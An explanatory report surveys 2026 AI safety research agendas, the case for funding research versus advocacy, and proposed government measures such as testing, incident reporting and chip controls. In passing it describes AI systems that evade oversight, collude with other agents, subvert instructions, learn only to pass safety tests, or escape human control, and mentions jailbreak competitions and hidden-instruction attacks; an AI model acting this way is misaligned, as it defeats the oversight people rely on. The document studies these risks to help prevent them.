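The development pillar follows the usual engineering steps of stating what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so. A mistake at the first step, such as choosing users' approval as the goal of training, can produce a chatbot that flatters them.

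Much of the 2026 text on building systems is about dangerous knowledge. A model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers can filter out documents about topics such as biological weapons before this stage, or they can train the model on everything and then try to suppress the dangerous parts, which is called machine unlearning.

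The effects of filtering seem to last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as safeguards added after pretraining did. Even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters. Researchers therefore still need a way to remove knowledge that someone with a copy of the model can't easily restore.

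Testing a new filter can be slow and expensive because researchers may have to train a model from scratch. The filter must also work in many languages and catch nearly all the dangerous text without discarding too much harmless text. Nobody yet knows which abilities filtering can prevent. It may work better for specialised facts about pathogens than for general skills such as programming, which a model can learn from many ordinary documents.

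Attackers can also make a model misbehave without altering it. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have made attacks take much more work, but that skilled people and automated attacks can still get past the safeguards consistently.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest building systems that lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent within one field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower acts alone but can do very little. People can easily control both, whereas a system with all three properties is the hardest kind to control. This is one of the few passages that question what frontier companies are trying to build, although the proposal is only a research direction.

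### Control and resilience

The control pillar covers ways to monitor deployed AI systems, including those that may try to evade oversight, and to intervene when they behave badly. Developers now use AI to supervise other AI, which is a growing concern, so researchers also need ways to check the supervising systems.

Societal resilience is the capacity of institutions and infrastructure to withstand AI failures and misuse that were not prevented. The 2025 Consensus covered it in about a page at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues later made it a separate pillar because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They cite cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encouraged people's harmful beliefs. The pillar also grew because it took in research on tracking AI across society, which used to belong to control. The Consensus treats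 resilience as a complement to prevention, whereas some critics of limits on AI development would rely mainly on resilience.

Incident reporting is a good example of the research involved. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss failures that companies notice and keep to themselves. A better system needs a common definition of an AI incident and rules about how serious an event must be to be reported, what the report should contain and who may read it. A threshold that is too low could bury important reports among trivial ones, while one that is too high would keep investigators from seeing the near misses that often precede an accident.

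Other resilience projects try to block an attack at a point outside the AI system. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, which would hinder someone who had already obtained instructions from an AI model for making a pathogen. Software companies could use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The need is growing quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

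Researchers also want to know more about what happens inside AI companies. Developers usually use their most capable models internally first, where outsiders cannot observe the effects. Bengio and colleagues say that even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research do not yet exist. They suggest tracking how companies divide research effort between people and machines, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated capabilities work.

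This pillar includes some non-technical work, such as teaching the public to recognise AI scams and redesigning markets and other institutions for a world with many AI agents. Including it is somewhat inconsistent with the decision to exclude policy research, and shows how hard it is to study resilience as a purely technical subject.

### Why open-weight models have their own priorities

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can block dangerous requests, suspend users and correct mistakes. Users of an open-weight model can switch off external filters and retrain the model to remove its refusals.

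This mattered less when open-weight models were far behind the frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they now trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Developers have recently classified some closed models as high-risk for cyber or biological misuse and added safeguards. If open-weight models reach the same level within a year, those safeguards will have given society only a short time to prepare.

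The Consensus therefore asks researchers to test open-weight models before release by retraining them for harmful purposes, as an attacker would. Bengio and colleagues say developers rarely do this now. Their other priorities are filtering training data, developing unlearning methods that survive retraining, and finding ways to trace where a harmful model came from. They also recommend more work on resilience, because they assume some dangerous models will spread whatever developers do.

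The Consensus also lists benefits of open-weight models, which distribute power more widely and let independent researchers examine how a system works. Keeping a model closed could hold back science or leave too much power with one company. The Consensus does not specify which models developers should keep closed, perhaps because its contributors would not have agreed. Several of them work for companies that have published model weights, including Alibaba and Meta.

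### Ten principles for AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by using a web browser or changing files on a computer. Companies deployed many more of them in 2025 and early 2026. Their mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's, since they act directly on other systems and people have less opportunity to step in. The 2026 edition therefore comes with a companion report on managing these risks, which sets out ten principles:

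| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task requires |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and who authorised it |
| Auditability | Secure records let investigators reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | Agents with more freedom or more sensitive work face stricter tests before release |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page |
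| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and multiply when agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | Monitors check that the agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop or reverse its actions, and it cannot prevent them |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted as it did |
| Human oversight | People make decisions at set points, especially before risky or irreversible actions |

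Most of these principles are familiar from computer security, and the writers looked for ones that several governments and companies had already adopted independently. Governments and companies in several countries agree on least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the access it needs. China's industry ministry tells organisations not to give agents administrator rights, and official guidance in Singapore also recommends limiting their access. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents in isolated environments with internet access off by default, and DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud have published similar measures or advice.

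This is better evidence that people agree on the principles than that the principles work. The writers relied heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do, and few of the examples measure whether a principle reduces accidents. Anthropic and Perplexity have both pointed out that people who must approve one action after another start to approve them without looking, which weakens human oversight. The companion report suggests saving human attention for the most consequential decisions and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. That could help, but an agent's good record on small tasks may be a poor guide to how it will behave when the stakes are higher.

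The paper acknowledges other gaps: practices for managing groups of interacting agents are still immature, and agents that improve themselves may no longer match the version that passed the tests. The principles cover agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused, but not an agent that works exactly as its engineers designed it and still effectively pursues misaligned goals. Such an agent is a central fear of many people who study loss of control.

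### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, unusually for a document asking for more research, that many "recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods." They mention better instructions to the model, extra training, simulated attacks and monitoring. In the chapter on development, they say only that "some" incidents were "likely" preventable. Neither passage gives a count or matches particular incidents to the safeguards that would have stopped them, so the claim rests largely on the contributors' judgement.

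The argument is most convincing for sexual deepfakes. The Consensus cites a UNICEF finding that people turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Developers already know how to remove abusive images from training data and make models refuse requests to undress people in photographs, and most reputable providers of closed models refuse such requests. Bengio and colleagues consider the science here comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Open-weight models are the exception because users can remove the safeguards.

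If they are right, funding new safety techniques would have done little to prevent these incidents. Bengio and colleagues accept this and blame weak market incentives. They ask for stronger accountability, though designing the rules for it is outside their scope. They also recommend studying the internal processes that lead companies to leave out safeguards or apply them badly.

### Do rivals share an interest in safety research?

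Both editions claim that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", in which competing companies and countries can cooperate without giving up much. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. The interest is mutual because a serious accident anywhere can make the public distrust a whole technology, and a criminal can use a model from one country to attack another. However, the definition is less demanding in the 2026 edition. It covers things developers could work on together with minimal risk, whereas the 2025 definition covered things they would benefit from sharing. A project could easily meet the 2026 definition without giving anyone a reason to take part.

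The main source for the claim is a study by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four ways in which cooperation might backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then looked at four areas of research:

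| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used | Inspectors learn about other equipment, or a rival hides a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing centre for safety research | A rival tampers with it or uses it for harmful projects |
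| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or techniques that make a model more capable |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification can often confirm a claim without revealing much else. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over one another's territory, but only with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly contain what is already common knowledge, and countries can adopt them separately, without opening their laboratories to one another.

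The Consensus includes "risk evaluations" in its list of promising areas, although Bucknall and colleagues placed evaluations in the more difficult group. Some tests are easy to share, such as those for false or biased answers, or for performance in different languages. Tests for weapons-related abilities are much harder to share, because their designers may need to draw on secret knowledge, and a precise measure of dangerous abilities could guide someone who wants to build a system that has them. Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second for promise in the IAPS survey, so some of the research that experts value most is also among the hardest for rivals to do together.

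This study is also limited as support because Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation and deliberately left its specific benefits for later work. They can show that a shared project would be fairly safe, but not that both sides would gain enough to make it worthwhile. The study isn't independent of the Consensus either. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, who was one of the Consensus's lead writers.

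Rival countries have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accident on either side could have started a war. The two countries later worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

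Sceptics reply that safety and capability are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, makes models better behaved but also more useful, so a country that shared such a method might strengthen its rival. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that developers could use research on supervising very capable systems to build AI that people can no longer monitor reliably. Some developers, they add, may label such work "safety" when it brings no overall safety benefit. This research is therefore a poor example of work that serves countries' mutual interest, at least until somebody shows that it helps safety more than capability.

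The example of aircraft makers is also weak evidence that AI companies would share safety information voluntarily, because aircraft makers cooperate under binding rules that mostly don't exist for AI.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led largely from China, covers similar topics. It recommends coordination on evaluations, verification, incident reporting, agents and open-weight models, as well as help for countries with less expertise. Its expert group left out military uses of AI, where rivals would probably find it hardest to cooperate. The overlap with the Consensus is encouraging, but the two documents are only partly independent because at least five people contributed to both.

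Agreement on research topics has not yet led to the same practices everywhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier research which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically. The case for a shared interest is perhaps strongest for incident reporting, because it requires little sensitive technology and everyone can learn from a failure. Yet fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference group examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The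 pilot would be a useful test of that shared interest, since companies and governments would have to disclose failures they might prefer to keep private.

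## Should more money go to research or to advocacy?

Funders who agree on research topics can still disagree about whether research is the best use of extra money. Some think AI safety still lacks the basic science that any safeguard or law would depend on. Others think governments already have more good advice than they act on, so extra money should go to people who brief lawmakers and draft bills.

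### The case for basic science

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for 2026, makes a detailed case for research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the non-profit in 2024. The agenda compares frontier AI development to alchemy, because developers add data and compute, train for longer and hope that good behaviour emerges, with little ability to predict what a model will do in conditions unlike its training.

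Training can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing, or because very different models would earn the same reward. A safe model and one that has only learned to pass safety tests may look identical during training, then behave differently when conditions change. Schmidt Sciences thinks most current methods improve behaviour in familiar situations without reliably changing what a model has learned.

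The agenda has three aims:

- Understand and forecast misalignment. For example, which signs during training best predict later misbehaviour, and do risks grow steadily with a model's size or appear suddenly?
- Measure and correct it. A good test would measure the right property, predict behaviour in real use, and stay informative after developers start training models to pass it.
- Supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. Weaker overseers might manage this by splitting a task into parts they can check, or by having models debate each other. Researchers would also look for ways to catch AI agents that cooperate to evade oversight.

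Policy and AI governance are out of scope, as are filters and similar safeguards. Weapons-related tests that need security clearance are also out of scope, even though weapons evaluations did well in the IAPS survey.

Schmidt Sciences offers one- to three-year grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million. It is most interested in ambitious projects at the larger size. Its first-round grants were smaller. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) reports that 27 projects shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each.

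Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes the economic argument for funding research. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have less reason to pay for basic science than for better products, because the benefits of basic science arrive slowly and go largely to other people. This is a standard and sound argument for charitable or public funding, but it applies to any safety work that companies neglect, including advocacy.

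The British government also funds research. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund that has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Some projects look for ways to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and others look for ways to design systems that would not try. Some of the money comes from outside government, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences are also backers.

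UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many researchers evidently want funding, though these figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals deserved it. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

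When the fund began, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. One response is to speed up alignment research, and another is to slow AI development, which requires political action.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shifted its focus to advocacy after about two decades of mainly technical work. In late 2020 its leaders concluded that a research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

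MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than its staff expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for instance, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

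One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader also disagreed, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

The change is also incomplete. MIRI (2025) projected spending of about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. It counts most of its governance work, such as studying how inspectors could monitor AI chips, as research. It also still supports a little technical alignment work.

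### A review that favours advocacy

Michael Dickens also favours advocacy. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned him to look for neglected projects in AI safety and governance, and his report covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. He recommends four projects: talking to policymakers about extinction risk, drafting legislation to reduce that risk, persuading AI companies to train models that take animal welfare into account, and working out how to protect animals once AI has transformed society.

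Dickens examined advocacy in more depth than research. To save time, he chose AI risk advocacy and animal welfare at the start and searched for projects only within them. He set technical research aside because it has more money and because funders with more expertise already look for neglected ideas there. He therefore mostly assumed that advocacy is more neglected than research, rather than concluding it from his survey of the 34 areas. He acknowledges this. He had three months and no policy background, and he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis.

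Dickens's main reason for urgency is that he sees a 25% to 75% chance of AI transforming society within five years, whereas he thinks most safety work would produce its best results over two decades or more. He also sees a gap between policy research and law. A legislator who worries about AI may be willing to sponsor a finished bill but not to write one, and he could name only three organisations that draft such bills.

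### What ControlAI has achieved

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published unusually detailed figures on its work with lawmakers. Its staff request a meeting, explain the risk of extinction and ask for public support. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), a team of fewer than 15 briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign, and the total number of British supporters passed 110. According to the report, the campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

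The British statement is milder than ControlAI's own aim. It cites experts' warnings about extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but it does not mention a ban. A signature therefore shows that a lawmaker takes the danger seriously, but not that they would vote to prohibit superintelligence.

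lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The last column below divides their figures for signatures by time and staff:

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | about 31 |
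| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

On this measure ControlAI did well, but Zero Hour may have done just as well. The Big Ask collected signatures faster than either, with many more staff, and ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI had a harder start, because in late 2024 only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, while the climate campaigns could build on years of public concern.

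The comparison isn't independent, because its authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose both facts and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the signatures will lead to enacted policy.

### Does neglect make advocacy a better buy?

The argument for moving money from research to advocacy depends on five claims:

1. Research reduces risk only if governments and companies adopt its results.
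2. Much less money goes into getting results adopted than into producing them.
3. Extra money achieves more where others have spent less.
4. Advocacy has a reasonable chance of success.
5. Time is short, so work that pays off soon is worth more.

The incidents that existing methods could have prevented are good evidence that adoption is a problem. But companies sometimes adopt safety techniques without a law or an advocacy campaign, because the techniques also make their products better. Training on people's ratings is an example.

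The evidence on spending is thin. The summary that Rethink Priorities prepared for the report cites "quick estimates" that implementation work gets less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the gap. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate, but this leaves out technical research. Schmidt Sciences said in 2025 that philanthropy, companies and governments all underfunded safety science. Both fields could be short of money, since each is tiny compared with the AI industry.

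Funding also changes quickly. MIRI raised $3.4 million in its December 2025 fundraiser, then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Public First Action, which does not campaign for a halt, received two gifts from Anthropic that together were four times the size of Schmidt Sciences' first round.

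If advocacy is neglected, it may be because donors have overlooked a good opportunity, or because they examined it and saw poor prospects. The Center for AI Policy, one of the three groups that Dickens found drafting bills, is now mostly defunct, which fits either explanation. The first dollars given to a cause usually do the most good, but this is not always true of advocacy. A campaign that persuades 45% of a legislature may still get no law passed, and a little more money might then secure a majority.

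Safety campaigners also have paid opponents, which researchers rarely do. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, so the comparison is not like-for-like, but it suggests that extra money for safety campaigns may achieve less than one would expect from the number of safety groups alone.

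On the chance of success, Dickens argues that researchers are clearly nowhere near solving alignment, while nobody knows how much effort good regulation would take. He points to public support for AI rules and to California's SB 1047, a safety bill that passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. But this compares a complete technical solution with a partial political one. It would be fairer to compare solving alignment with an enforceable worldwide halt, or a useful new test with a modest law. Dickens replies that legislators can strengthen weak laws later. Most of the historical examples he reviewed support this, but some point the other way.

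Advocacy could also do harm. Dickens thinks past warnings about powerful AI encouraged some people to build it first, so he wants campaigners to stress that it is dangerous whoever builds it. He is somewhat reassured by studies in which peaceful protests increased public support, but admits he has no direct evidence about other forms of advocacy.

It is hard to tell what effect any advocacy campaign had. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, and some might have spoken out anyway after reading the news. Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying in which most of the factors studied did not predict which side would win. One of the better predictors was the number of former policymakers among a side's lobbyists, which suggests that hiring such people may help. MIRI says it won't justify each project by a short, clear chain of results, because it wants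 freedom to try unusual things that each have a small chance of working. That is a reasonable way to run a risky programme, but it leaves donors with little to check. Research has the same problem, as MIRI's own failed research push shows.

The strongest reason not to neglect research is that many laws depend on measurements. Dickens would like a rule that stops companies from training larger systems when a certain warning sign appears, until they have taken certain precautions. Such a rule requires research into which signs are reliable and which precautions work. Schmidt Sciences says today's evaluations often fail where they matter most, and that developers can easily train models to pass many of them. A law based on such tests could give false reassurance.

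Advocates can reply that legislators could start with things that are easier to measure, such as compute, and that a ban on superintelligence would need fewer delicate tests than a licensing system. This is a good answer about how to start a halt, but it doesn't resolve how to decide when to end one. Bourgon concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed.

Short timelines don't clearly favour advocacy over research. They weaken the case for research that needs twenty years, but Schmidt Sciences' grants last only one to three years. Advocacy can be slow too. The Big Ask campaign took three and a half years to win a national law on climate change, which was already a familiar issue, and an international agreement on an unfamiliar one could easily take longer.

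The best use of extra money also depends on who is giving it. Governments and AI companies already pay for alignment research, but they are unlikely to fund campaigns for strict limits on their own activities. Such campaigns rely mainly on independent donors, and this reliance is a better argument for funding advocacy than any estimate of the funding ratio. Even so, an extra dollar probably does less for an organisation that has just tripled its reserves than for a small team, such as ControlAI's in Canada or Germany, which each had one employee in March 2026.

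## What are governments asked to do while AI development continues?

Most measures that roadmaps recommend to governments would let companies keep building more capable AI. Even groups that want a ban on superintelligence support such measures. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supports the Statement on Superintelligence but also wants off-switches, incident reports and better labour statistics. A government could introduce these without waiting for an international agreement.

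In early 2025 the Trump administration invited advice on its AI Action Plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* cover dangerous systems, jobs and ideological bias. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* deals mainly with competition between countries. The Action Fund based its proposals on *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) address India, which hosted the summit, and other countries that get most of their frontier AI from abroad.

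### Testing before release

Testing before release can reveal dangerous abilities while a developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Hendrycks and colleagues would make this testing mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators could see how a company uses a model internally before releasing it to the public, provided the company gives them enough access.

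Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute wants these countries to be able to audit the AI systems used within their borders, wherever the developer is based, and to name an office responsible for AI safety even if they have no dedicated institute. It also wants tests in more languages, because models trained mainly on data from richer countries may have safety gaps elsewhere. It suggests that India, with a market of 900 million consumers, join other emerging economies in demanding safety documents and tests before release, because companies that might ignore one small country would find it expensive to lose several large markets at once.

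"CERN for AI" is a proposed research facility that several governments would fund and run together, like the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The institute wants the facility to build up its capacity for safety testing before giving researchers access to compute and models.

Its American platform goes further, asking for an off-switch on every advanced AI system and a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves. The moratorium comes closest to a halt, although companies could continue with other systems. Before a system was built, somebody would have to judge whether it could escape, and evaluations are not yet good enough to settle that. With an off-switch, a developer could shut down its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

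### Incident reports and whistleblowers

AI companies often know about failures and new capabilities long before governments do. The Future of Life Institute wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, to specify which security incidents companies must always report. The Action Fund wants frontier developers to report more about new capabilities and risks, which would give officials some warning before an incident.

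Mandatory reports still depend on the company's honesty, so the Future of Life Institute also proposes a whistleblower programme for employees to report negligence or signs that a company is losing control of an AI system. The institute presents the programme partly as a way to encourage AI free from ideological bias, which could attract complaints about chatbots' politics and make safety warnings harder to notice.

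Some companies already disclose serious incidents voluntarily. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI for 80% to 90% of the work. The institute asked for a private briefing on such misuse for senior officials at the New Delhi summit. A legal duty to report would matter most for companies that would not disclose incidents voluntarily.

### Security of model weights

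Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying for the training, and can then remove the safeguards. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Specialists in the security rankings considered protecting weights important but expensive.

The Future of Life Institute proposes that the government grant AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they can prove they have protected their technology from foreign theft. This could work faster than a new security regulator because companies want that access and would have an immediate reason to comply. It would have less influence over a company that already had enough electricity.

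The institute also wants export controls on advanced models and an end to what it calls the free giveaway of American frontier technology to adversaries. These controls would presumably restrict open-weight releases by American companies, but they would not affect models that Chinese companies publish.

### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it builds or releases a model, whereas under a liability system it can proceed without permission but must pay for any harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability for AI developers, combined with mandatory testing. This spares officials from approving every model, and it gives a company reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. But damages are a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth.

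Companies might also try to blame the AI system itself. The Future of Life Institute therefore asks governments to outlaw legal personhood for AI, so that the companies and people behind a system remain responsible for what it does.

### Chip exports and location checks

The Action Fund would apply licensing to hardware instead. It wants strong export controls on advanced AI chips, a licensing and notification system for the chips those controls cover, better enforcement, and technology to verify each advanced chip's location. It aims to keep large amounts of compute away from terrorists and hostile governments.

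Smugglers get around the existing controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which endorses the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China illicitly in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so a small shipment can be very profitable. The bill would require location verification, which the Action Fund describes as proven and possible without hardware changes, backdoors or remote kill switches.

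One method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. This would show that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Beijing, but not who was using it. A Chinese company could still rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so governments would also need rules for cloud providers.

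### Workers, children and an unusual coalition

The proposals for workers are modest. The Future of Life Institute wants the US labour secretary to track how far AI could replace workers in each state. For the New Delhi summit, it asked governments to promote research on AI and employment, and warned that automating jobs such as call-centre work could keep poorer countries from becoming rich. Better figures might help governments plan retraining or benefits, but would not prevent job losses.

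The institute's proposals would protect children more directly. It wants emerging economies to require child-safety tests before companies release a model, and it cites cases in which chatbots contributed to users' suicides and delusions. In its American platform, it also asks for a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion, which could protect adults too.

Concern about work and families has brought AI safety groups some new allies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have endorsed it, including:

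- **labour:** the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation
- **faith and family:** the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!
- **politics and consumer rights:** Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause and Public Citizen
- **AI safety:** the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI

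Few of these groups would normally campaign together. The Future of Life Institute had already tried to interest religious conservatives in AI policy by asking the White House to consult its Faith Office and religious communities. Such a broad coalition can reach politicians in both American parties, and its members can want people to stay in charge without agreeing about extinction. They may agree less on specific laws, since a teachers' union may care most about AI in classrooms, whereas PauseAI wants to stop frontier training.

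Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. The coalition plans to coordinate policy campaigns, work with countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

### A national strategy for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues combine several of these measures in a national security plan based on nonproliferation, competitiveness and deterrence. Nonproliferation covers chip controls, protection of weights and safeguards on the models themselves, and is mainly a defence against terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness includes making more AI chips in the United States, which depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and writing laws for AI agents. The Action Fund also recommends easier immigration for AI specialists and secure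 supplies of drones and robots. These would be reasonable industrial policies even if AI turned out to be fairly safe.

Deterrence is the most disputed part. If the United States were about to build superintelligence alone, China would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. China could expect to be at the mercy of the United States if the United States kept control of the superintelligence, and might be destroyed along with everyone else if it didn't. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

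The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that no country will start a nuclear war because the victim would strike back. MAIM instead relies on striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers.

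Hendrycks and colleagues think countries already have the means and motive for such sabotage. They recommend making the standoff more stable by agreeing which activities are unacceptable, allowing inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper mixes a prediction with a recommendation. A reply defending the paper, posted beneath their article, concedes that the paper could have been clearer about this.

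The prediction fails if superintelligence would not let one country dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind in 2025, that it could steal American models, and that hardened nuclear forces might survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. The threat matters even if governments only fear this outcome, and AI companies' plans to automate research give them some reason to.

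### Can a country see and disable a rival's project?

A country can't deter work it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that well-resourced countries can access their information, and that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on a rival's AI.

Spies may still watch the wrong things. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials because better algorithms had reduced the infrastructure it needed. Spies who count chips could miss the next such advance, or raise a false alarm if China were stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold adds that several laboratories may share the work, and that agents sent to monitor a project may steal its secrets and speed up the race. The Modern War Institute's *An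 Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that governments would recognise the critical threshold in time.

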